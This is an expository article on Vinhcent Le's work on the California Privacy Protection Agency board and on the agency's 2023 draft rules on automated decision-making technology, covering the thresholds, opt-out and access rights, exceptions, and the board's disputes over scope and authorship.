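# Vinhcent Le and California's first draft rules on automated decision-making, 2022–2023

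## The law, the agency and Vinhcent Le's place in it

Vinhcent Le is a lawyer who sat on the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency from March 2021 until early 2025. The agency, which has five board members and a professional staff, writes and enforces the detailed rules under the state's main privacy statute. Le and another board member, Lydia de la Torre, made up its New Rules Subcommittee. Their task was to advise the full board on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making, three subjects that voters had assigned to the agency in 2020. The agency released its first draft rules on automated decision-making in November 2023, and the board considered them on 8 December. That draft had no legal force. The board did not adopt a final version until July 2025, after both Le and de la Torre had left.

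### What Proposition 24 changed

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave residents the right to find out what personal information a business held about them, have it deleted, and stop its sale. The act grew out of a ballot measure led by Alastair Mactaggart, who had worked in real estate. Mactaggart then wrote a second measure, Proposition 24, according to *About CalPrivacy* by the California Privacy Protection Agency, which now uses the name CalPrivacy. Voters approved the measure on 3 November 2020. By July 2023 Mactaggart sat on the agency's five-member board, which was deciding how to interpret the measure he had written.

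Proposition 24 amended the 2018 act without renaming it, so "CCPA" now means the amended statute. It gave residents the right to correct wrong information and to limit what businesses do with sensitive information, such as health data or precise location. It also extended the existing right to stop businesses from selling personal data, so that residents could also stop them from passing it to other companies for advertising that follows people from site to site. The measure also created the agency. The state's Attorney General had previously written and enforced the regulations. The agency took over writing them and gained its own enforcement powers, while the Attorney General kept the power to bring civil cases.

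The CCPA does not reach every organisation. In 2023 it covered for-profit companies doing business in California that met any one of these tests:

- gross revenue above $25 million in the previous year;
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more residents or households a year;
- earning at least half of annual revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

The act does not cover a welfare office or police department that scores people by algorithm or, in most cases, a charity. It also exempts much of the medical, credit-reporting and bank data that federal law already governs. But it defines "consumer" broadly, as any California resident. Employers were exempt for most of the information they held on staff and job applicants until that exemption lapsed on 1 January 2023. From then on, a warehouse worker was a "consumer" in relation to a large enough employer.

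### Two instructions and what they left open

The agency's mandate for the new rules sits in section 1798.185 of the Civil Code, in two paragraphs then numbered (a)(15) and (a)(16).

Paragraph (a)(15) requires the agency to write rules for businesses whose handling of personal information presents a "significant risk" to people's privacy or security. The rules must make these businesses carry out a thorough and independent cybersecurity audit every year and submit a risk assessment to the agency "on a regular basis". In the assessment, the business weighs the benefits of its processing to itself, the consumer, other stakeholders and the public against the risks to the consumer's rights. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the processing where the privacy risks outweigh the benefits. Businesses need not divulge trade secrets.

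Paragraph (a)(16), a single sentence, requires the agency to issue rules on people's access and opt-out rights when businesses use automated decision-making technology (ADMT), including profiling. When someone asks for access, the business must give meaningful information about the logic of the decision process and describe its likely outcome for that person.

That is nearly all the guidance the drafters had. The statute does not define ADMT. It defines profiling as automated processing of personal information to evaluate a person's work performance, health, interests and movements, among other things, in words very close to those of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but leaves the agency to define the term further. The GDPR confines its main rule on automated decisions to those made *solely* by machine and with legal or similarly significant effects. The Californian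 sentence has neither limit. Read literally, it could cover a program that ranks job applicants for a manager who makes her own decision, and perhaps even the spreadsheet she uses to make it. It also doesn't list any exceptions to the opt-out, or settle whether a person who opts out gets a human decision or no service.

The CCPA has no separate section for the right to opt out of automated decisions, as it does for each of its other consumer rights, with conditions and exceptions. The right exists only to the extent that the agency's rules create it. *California Signals Strong Regulation of Automated Decision-Making Technologies*, a law-firm commentary published in the National Law Review in December 2023, called the scope of the right "murky" for this reason.

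Paragraph (a)(15) also gave the drafters little guidance. It lists some factors for judging significant risk in cybersecurity audits, including the size and complexity of the business, but none for risk assessments. The drafters therefore had to create the thresholds, which are lists of the technology uses that trigger the duties, and most of the later disputes were over those lists. The statute set a deadline of 1 July 2022 for final rules, which the agency missed by about three years.

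### From draft to binding rule

California regulations normally begin in a non-binding preliminary stage, in which an agency consults and circulates drafts. The drafts of late 2023 were part of this stage. When the agency released the ADMT text, it said it expected to begin formal rulemaking the following year.

Formal rulemaking follows the state's Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes the proposed text, a statement of its reasons and an estimate of the economic effects, then takes public comments for at least 45 days. If it makes substantive changes to the text, it must open another comment period, usually of 15 days. It must also answer the comments in writing. The papers for the final vote on these rules, listed on the page for the California Privacy Protection Agency's *July 24, 2025 Board Meeting* (2025), include the text, a draft final statement of reasons, an appendix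 of comment summaries and responses, and the state's economic impact form.

Rules with an economic impact above $50 million need a fuller study, the standardized regulatory impact assessment, which goes to the state's Department of Finance. Opponents of a rule often take their strongest figures from it. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2025) for 7 March, a speaker for a coalition of business groups says the assessment of the agency's package showed about $3.5 billion in direct costs and a possible loss of 126,000 jobs. The speaker also cites a former state finance director's view that the agency had overstated the benefits.

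The last step is review by the Office of Administrative Law, a state body that examines regulations before they take effect. It checks, among other things, that the agency had authority to make the rule, that the record shows a need for it, and that the people it affects can easily understand the text. It does not judge whether the policy is wise. A provision that can reasonably be read in two ways is presumed unclear and can be rejected for that reason alone. A rule that only told businesses to be fair when they make important decisions by computer would probably fail this review, which partly explains why the drafters needed definitions, lists of covered uses and itemised contents for each notice.

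These rules moved more slowly than the outline suggests. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Summary table of motions* lists the main votes as follows.

| Date | What the board decided | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2023 | Return the ADMT and risk assessment drafts to staff for revision | 5–0 on each |
| 8 March 2024 | Authorise staff to advance the revised drafts to formal rulemaking | 3–2 |
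| 8 November 2024 | Begin formal rulemaking on a larger package that included them | 4–1 |
| 1 May 2025 | Modify the text and take further comments until 2 June | 5–0 |
| 24 July 2025 | Adopt the rules and file them with the Office of Administrative Law | 5–0 |

The July 2025 motion also let staff withdraw the file if they thought disapproval by the office was a serious legal risk, so the board did not regard the office's review as a formality.

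### Why two people did the early work

The Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act, California's open-meeting law for state bodies, limited how the board could work. Jennifer Urban, the board's chair, used to explain the law at the start of meetings. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (July 2023), she says that the board must give ten days' notice of a meeting and that members may discuss only what is on the agenda. If a member of the public raises something else, board members can listen but not reply.

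The harder restriction is that a majority of a state body may not discuss its business outside a public meeting announced in advance, even through a chain of calls in which one member calls a second and the second calls a third. On a board of five, a majority is three, so any two members may talk privately about a draft, but they break the law if either of them then discusses it with a third.

The act also requires an advisory committee of three or more people to meet in public, with notice and an agenda, if the board created it. A committee of two is exempt if it only advises and the board has not delegated any of its powers to it. So at most two board members could go through a long technical text line by line with staff without calling a public meeting each time. The other three could not join that discussion until the draft came before the board in open session.

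The board had to be careful even after a vote. In December 2023, when it voted to advance a companion set of updates to its existing rules, it allowed individual members to send staff further comments "in one-way communications", meaning that staff could not pass them on to other members and start a debate.

This arrangement makes it hard to establish who was responsible for what. The board's debates are on the record almost word for word, but there are no transcripts of the two members' conversations with each other or with staff. Le's public statements are therefore easy to find, while most of what he argued for and gave up in private with de la Torre is not. In *A New Landmark for Consumer Control Over Their Personal Information* (2023), its announcement of the ADMT draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency credits the subcommittee with having "drafted the proposed regulations" and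 also thanks staff for their work on them, but it does not explain how the work was divided.

### Le's route to the board and off it

Le came to the agency from advocacy. He studied political science at the University of California, San Diego, and law at UC Irvine, and joined the California bar in 2017, according to CalChamber Alert's *California Officials Announce Appointments to California Privacy Protection Agency Board* (2021). He had started at the Greenlining Institute as a fellow in 2016, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The institute is a nonprofit in Oakland that works on economic opportunity for communities of colour, and its name is a play on redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there. Le became its technology equity attorney. Much of his work there was on broadband funding, the state's subsidised telephone programme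 and laptops for low-income students.

Le also worked on algorithms. In February 2021, a month before his appointment, Greenlining published *Algorithmic Bias Explained: How Automated Decision-Making Becomes Automated Discrimination*, which he co-wrote, according to Governing's *Vinhcent Le*. A system that learns from past decisions on loans or jobs can repeat the discrimination in them. Removing race from the data does not solve this, because other information, such as a postcode, can stand in for it. The report called for more transparency about such systems and more accountability for the people who run them. Le's views on the subject were therefore public before he had any power over it. They are useful context for his later defence of the drafts, though they do not show that any particular clause was his.

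State officials announced the first board on 17 March 2021. Under the statute, the Governor picks two members, including the chair, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly pick one each. The Speaker, Anthony Rendon, chose Le. The California Attorney General's *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments* (2021) also describes the other members. Urban, whom Governor Gavin Newsom made chair, taught at the law school of the University of California, Berkeley, and directed policy initiatives at its technology law clinic. De la Torre, the Senate's nominee, taught privacy law at Santa Clara University, was leaving a law firm to take the seat, and had particular expertise in the GDPR. Board members receive $100 a day, so the role was part-time public service.

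The New Rules Subcommittee thus paired a civil-rights advocate with a specialist in European data protection, and the two paragraphs they had to turn into rules draw on both traditions. The public record indicates which of them wanted what only where one of them spoke in a meeting.

De la Torre left first. Her three-year term ended in March 2024, and Drew Liebert, a former chief of staff to the Senate majority leader, replaced her, according to *New member of the CPPA Board appointed* from the IAPP, the main professional association for privacy specialists. The board later passed a resolution in her honour, *in Recognition and Appreciation of Distinguished Service by Lydia de la Torre* (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024), which says that she "helped shape" proposed CCPA regulations but not which ones. Such tributes are generous by nature, so this one is weak evidence about any particular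 draft.

Le stayed for about another year. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) still listed him as a member at its meeting of 27 January 2025, during the formal comment period, which the agency had just extended to 19 February because of the Los Angeles fires. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2025) for 6 and 7 March omits him from its list of members and includes an item welcoming Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy scholar at Berkeley. Since the law requires ten days' notice, the change probably came by about 24 February. Urban said on 6 March that Nonnecke was "taking over for Vinhcent Le" as the Assembly's appointee, but gave no reason (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings*, 2025).

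Board members serve at the pleasure of whoever holds the power to appoint them. By 2025 Robert Rivas had succeeded Rendon as Speaker, and he appointed Nonnecke, as CITRIS's *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board* announced. The agency's papers don't show whether Le wanted to leave or Rivas wanted someone else. Le later became vice president for AI policy at TechEquity, a Californian advocacy group.

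## How the public was consulted and who wrote the drafts

Over the two years before the drafts appeared, several people shared the jobs of deciding what to ask the public, choosing the policies, writing the text and arguing for it afterwards. To say that Le led the work on the new rules could mean that he did any of these jobs.

Chris Thompson, one of the first board members of the California Privacy Protection Agency, recalled in December 2022 that it had started with five part-time members and some staff on loan, according to the agency's transcript. Urban later said work on the automated decision-making draft began in September 2021. At that point the agency had few people besides the board members to do the work.

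### The first round, 2021–2022

The agency first called for written comments before it had a proposal. The comment period ran from 22 September to 8 November 2021, according to the IAPP's *CPPA releases public comments for CPRA regs* (2021). The agency asked what "significant risk" should mean, what audits and assessments should involve, and whether the rules should restrict or ban activities that posed an undue risk, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *CPRA Update*. It also asked how to define automated decisions and what businesses should tell consumers about them, according to a summary on JD Supra, which republishes law-firm commentary.

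According to another JD Supra article, the answers ran to nearly 900 pages. The invitation also covered many other parts of the privacy law, so the total is a poor guide to interest in automated decisions.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, and three allied organisations gave one of the fuller answers on that subject. Their *Comments to the CPPA* (2021) asked for rigorous risk assessments wherever a business's processing could reasonably harm someone's privacy or security. It also asked that businesses be as open as possible about automated systems and that people be able to opt out of them with minimal trouble. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, filed jointly with the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. Businesses also responded, including the Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers.

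The agency next heard from experts at two days of informational sessions, on 29 and 30 March 2022. The second day covered risk assessments and automated decisions, according to WilmerHale's *California Privacy Protection Agency Board Conducts Pre-Rulemaking Sessions* (2022). The presenters listed for that day in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcribed Recorded Public Meeting* (2022) include Safiya Noble, who wrote a well-known book on bias in search engines, and Andrew Selbst and Margot Kaminski, two law professors who study the regulation of algorithms. Gwendal Legrand came from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators. According to Mondaq's *California Privacy Protection Agency Holds Informational Hearings* (2022), the agency's board members attended but presented no views of their own. The sessions therefore don't show what Le concluded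 from what he heard.

Stakeholder sessions followed on 4–6 May, by video and telephone, for businesses, advocacy groups and anyone else who wanted to speak. Scott (2022), in *CPPA to Hold Pre-Rulemaking Stakeholder Sessions*, reported that people could join the general comment period without signing up, but that speakers had a time limit. The agency released the programme only the day before the sessions opened. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on privacy policy, was among those that testified on automated decisions.

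The agency then put the subject aside for months. In July 2022 it published a different package, which updated the existing privacy regulations, and in December it was still working through the comments. Urban told the board that month that the agency's two most immediate tasks had been to finish this package and to build up the agency itself. By then the statutory deadline had passed without a draft.

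### The second round, 2023

The New Rules Subcommittee restarted the work. Its report on gathering information for what Urban called "a potential future rulemaking package" was the only rulemaking item on the agenda for the 16 December 2022 meeting. The board acted on the plan, and on 10 February 2023 the agency issued a second invitation to comment, according to *California Moves Closer to Finalizing Updated CCPA Regulations* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Wiley. The comment period closed on 27 March.

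This invitation covered only the subcommittee's three subjects and was more practical. JD Supra (2023) reported that the agency asked which laws and best practices already applied to automated decisions and which technologies businesses were using. The agency also invited people to propose wording for the regulations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CPPA Solicits Comments on Cyber Audits, Risk Assessment, and AI Tech* (2023).

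The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Preliminary Rulemaking Activities on Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, and Automated Decisionmaking* lists 59 submissions, totalling about 1,050 pages. Two are from the same company, and one, from a children's advocacy institute at the University of San Diego, runs to 224 pages. Nearly half of the 59 came from trade associations, chambers of commerce and similar business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the American Staffing Association. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and hiring, sent its own submission. Only five came from groups that campaign for consumers, children or digital rights, although EPIC also wrote its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023) on behalf of two other organisations. The agency also heard from two public bodies, the federal standards institute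 NIST and Colorado's Department of Law.

Business and consumer groups that spoke to the board about the drafts on 8 December 2023 disagreed about how much technology the rules should cover. The Bay Area Council, which represents 320 large employers around San Francisco, said the definitions of AI and automated decision-making were so broad that they could cover even simple algorithms. Consumer Reports welcomed the broad definition of automated decision-making technology. Its speaker argued that these tools can be risky even when a human reviewer has the power to step in.

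They disagreed just as strongly about risk assessments. The Bay Area Council said the draft went well beyond other states' laws and beyond California's own. Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports, who had co-written its March submission, thought the requirements would probably be the strongest attached to any comprehensive privacy law in the country. He still wanted yearly reviews, where the draft offered three years as one option, and a public version of every assessment. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, feared that people could use public-records requests to get confidential information from the assessments that businesses sent to the agency.

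Edwin Lombard, a speaker representing small business owners, accused the agency of a "longstanding pattern of ignoring the concerns of small businesses". The agency had given them a chance to comment in writing, and the 2023 list includes a joint submission led by the California Hispanic Chambers of Commerce. But the agency did not have to answer comments at this preliminary stage, so it is hard to tell how much weight the drafters gave them or to trace a clause in the drafts to any one submission.

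### The July presentation and the September draft

Le led most visibly on 14 July 2023, when he opened the subcommittee's presentation to the board in Oakland. The presentation previewed the uses of technology that might trigger the new duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Regulator Previews Intentions for Cybersecurity, Privacy, and Automated Decisionmaking Regulations* (2023) described the subcommittee as "responsible for drafting new regulations under the statute".

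The roll call in the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript lists Le, de la Torre and Urban as present and Mactaggart as absent, and no fifth member was called. Le and de la Torre presented the subcommittee's proposals, so Urban was the only board member taking part who had not helped to prepare them. The discussion therefore gave little indication of what the full board would accept.

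The first draft rules on risk assessments came before the board on 8 September, along with a draft on cybersecurity audits. Outsiders again took these to be the subcommittee's work. In *CA Privacy Agency Rolls Out Preliminary AI Regs*, apparently about the September texts, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog wrote that "a subcommittee has released preliminary language".

At that meeting the board also took the cybersecurity draft out of the subcommittee so that each of the other members could give comments directly to staff. The risk assessment draft stayed with Le and de la Torre, who revised it in response to the board's comments.

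### The dispute over authorship

The agency released the ADMT draft and the revised risk assessment draft on 27 November 2023. Hintze Law's *California Issues Discussion Draft of Regulations on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2023) quotes the agency as saying that the purpose was to "facilitate Board discussion and public participation".

The claim that the subcommittee had drafted the ADMT rules comes from the press release, in the line that identifies Le as the speaker of a quotation. It is easy to read too much into this claim. In the quotation, Le praises the draft for allowing responsible use of the technology with "appropriate guardrails", but does not claim to have written it.

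De la Torre disputed the label early in the 8 December meeting. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript, she said the three sets of rules were at different stages. The subcommittee had passed the cybersecurity draft to staff and still held the risk assessment draft. The ADMT text was "actually a staff draft", sent out early to save time.

The question came up again after a long discussion of the ADMT rules. Urban said she had understood that the subcommittee had done a lot of work on them. De la Torre replied that there had been a miscommunication and that the document should have carried a staff label. By the time anyone noticed, she said, it was too late to change it because posting anything on the agency's website took two weeks. She said the subcommittee had not had "a full opportunity to review it" and that she expected to present the subcommittee's own version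 at the next meeting.

Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, disagreed, saying staff had held "multiple rounds of discussions with the subcommittee on this draft". Neelofer Shaikh, an agency lawyer, later added that the subcommittee had been able to comment on the conditions on one of the exceptions.

Le's account fell between the two. He said the idea had been that the subcommittee "would see it one more time", which implies that he and de la Torre had already seen the draft but had not finished with it.

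Most likely, staff wrote the text, the two members commented on it more than once, and the agency published it before the members had approved it. If so, the press release overstated the subcommittee's role by saying that it "drafted" the rules. Laird's objection also holds, because de la Torre could have left listeners thinking that the subcommittee was less involved than it was.

Staff said the subcommittee had recommended the threshold for behavioural advertising, meaning advertising based on a profile of someone's interests and activity. No one said whether Le, de la Torre or both had proposed it. Shaikh credited staff with identifying the weak position of employees, which was the reason for the threshold on profiling at work.

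Even a "subcommittee draft" could include text written by staff. De la Torre used that label for the risk assessment rules, then told the board that staff had drafted the two and a half pages on how businesses would submit their assessments. The label seems to have indicated who controlled a text at the time.

### Le gives up the draft

Who controlled the draft mattered because de la Torre wanted to rework the ADMT rules. She preferred a narrower right to opt out, with narrower exceptions and a name that consumers would recognise, and said she would like to bring these changes back in a subcommittee draft. She and Le would shape the next version if the text returned to the subcommittee, but would have no special say in it if staff took over.

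Le at first suggested, as a compromise, that the subcommittee keep the draft for about two more weeks and then release it to staff. He was worried about the timetable but said he would accept whatever the full board decided. Earlier in the day he had supported moving the cybersecurity rules forward "as quickly as we can". Urban wanted to hear from the other members sooner.

By the end of the discussion, Le had dropped the two-week idea. He said the rest of the board had given so much feedback that he doubted the subcommittee should write the next draft. He was content with Urban's plan to give the job to staff.

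Le and de la Torre had already disagreed that day over the cybersecurity rules, when Mactaggart proposed deleting a sentence that mentioned psychological harm to consumers. De la Torre supported him, arguing that security professionals are not trained to judge such harm. Le defended the sentence, saying that it only concerned whether a data leak could cause that kind of harm.

Urban set out separate motions for the three texts. Staff would prepare the cybersecurity rules for formal rulemaking. For the ADMT and risk assessment drafts, they would take account of the day's discussion, collect comments from individual members and return with revised versions at a later meeting. The board approved the ADMT and risk assessment motions 5–0 each.

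The motions ended the subcommittee's control of both drafts, and from then on Le could comment to staff on the same terms as any other board member. The unanimous votes did not signal support for the drafts, because the members had not approved the thresholds, the opt-out right or its exceptions, and had not sent either text to formal rulemaking. Mactaggart voted for the ADMT motion even though he had just warned that the employee provisions would open "a huge can of worms".

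## The draft right to refuse automated decisions and the dispute over its scope

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) defined automated decision-making technology (ADMT) broadly in its *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023). The term covered any software or other process that handles people's personal information and relies on computation, even if only in part, to reach a decision, carry one out or help a person decide. Examples included machine learning and statistics, and all profiling counted. A manager who consulted a spreadsheet of staff sales before setting bonuses would have been using ADMT.

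Kristen Anderson, a lawyer for the California Privacy Protection Agency, told its board on 8 December 2023 that the draft did not regulate every use of ADMT, according to the agency's transcript. The duties would have applied only if the CCPA covered the business and the business used ADMT in a way that met a listed threshold. Using ADMT to decide bonuses would have met one because bonuses are pay. Software that scheduled a customer's sofa delivery would also have been ADMT, but its use would not have met any threshold.

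### The six thresholds

The list covered these uses:

1. decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", meaning those that give or deny people lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, jobs, contract work, pay, healthcare or essential goods and services;
2. profiling employees, contractors, job applicants or students, for example with keystroke loggers, location trackers or automated emotion assessment;
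3. profiling people in publicly accessible places such as shops, hospitals and streets, for example with facial recognition or licence-plate readers;
4. profiling people for behavioural advertising;
5. profiling anyone the business knows to be under 16;
6. using personal information to train ADMT.

The draft marked behavioural advertising, under-16s and training as options for the board to discuss. Staff recommended keeping all six thresholds for public comment, but said they would need to refine the wording on under-16s and training if the board chose to pursue them.

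The advertising option went further than the CCPA's existing opt-out from cross-site advertising. It would also have let people stop a shop from profiling them by their past purchases to advertise its own goods. A business that knew someone was under 16 would have needed their consent before profiling them for advertising, or a parent's consent if the child was under 13.

### Notice, opt-out and access

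Before using ADMT for a listed purpose, a business had to give the person a pre-use notice. The notice had to state the purpose in plain language, and a phrase like "to improve our services" was too vague. The notice also had to explain how to opt out and how to request information later. People could follow a link or open a further layer of the notice to learn how the system worked, which factors most affected its output and what part a human would play in the decision. The business also had to say whether anyone had evaluated the system for validity, reliability and fairness, and what the evaluation found.

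If someone opted out at this point, the business could not process their information with that technology. If they opted out later, the business had to stop within 15 business days and could no longer use or keep the personal information the system had already processed. It also had to pass the request on to its contractors and wait at least a year before asking the person to change their mind. A cookie banner did not count as a way to opt out, because cookies concern the collection of data and not necessarily its use in decisions.

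People who did not refuse an automated decision could ask for an explanation afterwards. The business had to disclose the system's output about them, how it had used that output, what else it had considered and how the system's logic applied to them. It also had to show the range of possible outputs, for example by listing the five most common results and the percentage of people who received each. If it had refused someone a job or cut their pay, it had to tell them about this right of access without being asked.

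### When a business could refuse an opt-out

A business did not have to offer an opt-out if its use of ADMT was necessary for one of these purposes and served no other:

- preventing, detecting and investigating security incidents that affected personal information;
- resisting fraud and other malicious or illegal actions against the business;
- protecting people's lives and physical safety;
- providing a good or service that the person had specifically requested.

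These exceptions did not apply to behavioural advertising, so people could always refuse it. A business relying on an exception still had to give a pre-use notice, but it could leave out details that would compromise its security, fraud prevention or safety work.

The exception for requested goods and services caused the most trouble. Jeffrey Worthe, the board's fifth member, worried that businesses could "drive a lot of things through it". The draft tried to prevent this by requiring the business to show that it had no reasonable alternative to ADMT. If anyone in its industry, or a similar one, had ever provided something similar by another method, the draft presumed that the business had an alternative too. The business could rebut the presumption by proving any one of three things:

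- An alternative would be futile. A job-matching service might have only a few hours to screen thousands of résumés for same-day work.
- An alternative would produce a less valid, reliable and fair result. Another way of screening résumés might be more likely to disadvantage a legally protected group.
- Developing an alternative would cause extreme hardship. A company with 20 employees and $25 million in revenue might have to hire 50 specialists.

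The presumption made little difference to what a business had to prove, which was one of the same three things even if nobody in its industry had ever used another method. The business also had to document its reasoning and give that documentation to the agency within five business days of a request. Worthe suggested allowing ten, because a letter might sit unopened for two.

Mactaggart objected to the whole test. If Worthe orders a car through an app, he said, the company needs its software to send the car, and he could not see how making the company prove that no other method would work would protect anyone's privacy. He also worried about small businesses that had just bought a software package. He would have required only that the use be necessary and that the business be able to show this if asked. His version would have been easier to comply with, but it would have left each business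 to decide what "necessary" meant until the agency challenged it. Neelofer Shaikh said staff were trying to work out where to draw that line and asked board members for suggestions.

### One applicant, step by step

Shaikh's best example was a job interview in which the employer uses emotion-recognition technology to analyse the applicant's personality. Suppose a retailer with $40 million in revenue, enough for the CCPA to cover it, interviews applicants by video and uses software to score their enthusiasm from their faces and voices. The software is ADMT even if a recruiter makes the final choice, because the score helps the recruiter decide. Its use meets two thresholds, because hiring is a significant decision and the draft named emotion assessment as a way of profiling applicants.

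Before the interview, the retailer has to send the applicant a pre-use notice stating that the software will score her enthusiasm and explaining which features of her face and voice matter most and how the recruiter will use the score. If nobody has evaluated the software for validity, reliability and fairness, the retailer has to disclose that in the notice.

If the applicant opts out, the retailer can still interview her but cannot run the software on the recording. Shaikh said she should not lose the job opportunity for opting out, because the CCPA prohibits discrimination against people who use their rights. Shaikh also said that none of the exceptions would apply. Scoring enthusiasm does not protect anyone's data or safety, and an applicant has not asked the retailer for a service in the ordinary sense. Even if she had, employers have long interviewed people without this software, so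 the retailer would have to overcome the presumption. Its best argument would be that human interviewers are less fair than the software, and it would need evidence for that.

If she accepts the scoring and does not get the job, the retailer has to tell her that it made a decision about her, that she can ask how it used the software, and that she can complain to the agency and the Attorney General. If she asks, she gets her score, an explanation of how the system reached it, any other factors behind the decision, and the range of possible scores. She has no right to have a person reconsider the rejection.

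Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports pointed out that the notice did not have to explain what would happen after someone opted out. She thought anyone deciding whether to refuse a résumé-screening tool would want to know. She also asked the board to forbid a business from using a tool if it could not explain specifically and accurately why it had refused someone a service.

### Badges, call centres and truck drivers

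Mactaggart wanted to delete the threshold for profiling workers and students because he thought the workplace provision would let employees opt out of ordinary management. He supported the options on behavioural advertising, under-16s and training, and he liked the threshold for significant decisions if staff tightened it a little.

His simplest example was a badge that records when an employee arrives, used to check attendance. He also described call centre software that shows one person taking two calls an hour and another taking 27. Employees should know about such monitoring, he said, but the board ran "a privacy agency" and should not redesign human resources. His preferred test was whether an employee could reasonably expect the monitoring. An employer would fail that test if it searched for workers with expensive medical problems before a round of layoffs or tracked down union organisers.

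Shaikh replied that people can leave a website much more easily than a job. She also thought the exceptions would deal with many of the objections. An employer could refuse an opt-out from profiling that was necessary to stop staff bypassing its security controls, but could not refuse one from a wellness programme that tracked their movements.

Mactaggart was right about the call centre. The draft's definition of profiling included analysing a person's performance at work, and none of the exceptions obviously covered comparing call rates. De la Torre pointed out that the exception for requested services would not help employers, because employees do not request a service from them. The badge example is less clear, because unlocking a door does not evaluate anyone, though using the records to judge someone's reliability probably would. Mactaggart's example of software that detects tired truck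 drivers was weaker, since the draft had an exception for protecting life and safety, but he doubted that it went far enough.

Urban questioned whether monitoring truck drivers made the roads safer. She cited Professor Karen Levy's research on long-haul drivers and said the surveillance was partly meant to make them drive faster and rest less. She wanted to hear from the public and experts before deciding.

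### The search for a narrower right

De la Torre agreed that the draft covered too much, but she wanted to rewrite the right instead of deleting the part on work. She said the staff's approach gave people a broad right with broad exceptions and made businesses prove that their technology was not harmful. She preferred a right to opt out of "intrusive profiling", with narrower exceptions. As a teacher, she could take attendance on paper or in her university's software, and she did not see why using the software should give students a right to refuse.

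De la Torre asked staff for an example of profiling at work that was not intrusive but still justified an opt-out. Shaikh offered the emotion-recognition interview, but de la Torre replied that this was intrusive, so her narrower right would cover it. Staff did not give another example that satisfied her.

She had a second reason for wanting the change. She thought the CCPA's right to opt out of the "sale" of data had worked because people knew what a sale was. The draft left the name of the ADMT opt-out link blank for public comment. If companies had to offer a link labelled "intrusive profiling", some might drop the practice to avoid embarrassment.

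Shaikh answered that the CCPA did not define "intrusive" or "surveillance", and that staff would struggle to define them clearly enough for California's rulemaking law. Staff would have to decide which practices counted, and could end up with much the same lists. This was a good objection to using the words without defining them, but it did not answer de la Torre's complaint that the existing list was too long. Nobody proposed a definition that day.

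The two members also agreed that the threshold for significant decisions needed work. It covered "independent contracting opportunities", which Mactaggart feared would include every time Uber offered a ride to one driver and not another.

Ronak Daylami, speaking for the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), said that the opt-outs for behavioural advertising and training amounted to rewriting the CCPA. She also argued that employers should not have to offer an opt-out when their use of the technology was job-related and consistent with business necessity. Anderson had already answered part of this for the agency when he said that the statute's instruction on ADMT lacks the GDPR's limits. That supports a broad reading of the statute, but it does not show that voters expected one.

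Le took almost no part in this argument. When the board reached the ADMT draft, he spoke only about procedure. He had commented on its scope once, during the earlier discussion of risk assessments. Mactaggart had complained that the ADMT definition covered nearly all software and that the threshold for public places would cover anyone using an app in the street. Le replied that "systematic" was something he would "potentially like to add to that definition". It is unclear whether he meant the ADMT definition or the public-places threshold, but he was evidently willing to narrow the draft.

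### March 2024: Le defends the scope

After the board returned the text in December, staff combined it with the risk assessment rules in a 35-page *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024). According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript of the 8 March meeting, speakers described two important concessions. Technology that helped a person decide was now covered only if it "substantially" facilitated the decision, and a business could avoid offering some opt-outs by letting people appeal to a human.

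Bruno O'Neal of the California Nurses Association opposed both changes. Hospitals often call their algorithms advisory, O'Neal said, but many nurses risk discipline if they do not follow the recommendations. CalChamber still thought the definition covered spreadsheets and objected that the advertising threshold remained.

Mactaggart and de la Torre wanted to wait. De la Torre expected a lawsuit over the agency's authority and proposed a two-month delay so that a new subcommittee, including Mactaggart, could work on the scope. Le did not think more time would change anyone's mind. He said he had been "wrestling with scope for years" and that formal public comments might bring him closer to Mactaggart's view.

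Le was firmer on the law. He said the rules were within the agency's authority, and that he wanted his view on record in case the transcript came up in court. He added that many organisations that disagreed had a vested interest. Laird, the agency's general counsel, agreed with that assessment. Le's remark about vested interests was fair, but it did not answer the objection from Mactaggart, who had written the ballot measure and had no obvious reason to weaken it.

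Le then moved to advance the rules, and Worthe seconded the motion. Urban agreed to take the less controversial updates to existing rules separately. The board voted 3–2 to advance the ADMT and risk assessment drafts. Le was almost certainly in the majority, since Le, Worthe and Urban had all spoken in favour of advancing them, and Mactaggart and de la Torre had spoken against.

### What survived

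The agency held three more public sessions in May 2024, including one in Los Angeles and one in Fresno. The board voted 4–1 that November to begin formal rulemaking. Mactaggart cast the only vote against, so Le again voted in favour. In written comments the following February, CalChamber (2025) still argued that the rules exceeded the agency's authority and intruded on work by the Legislature and the Governor.

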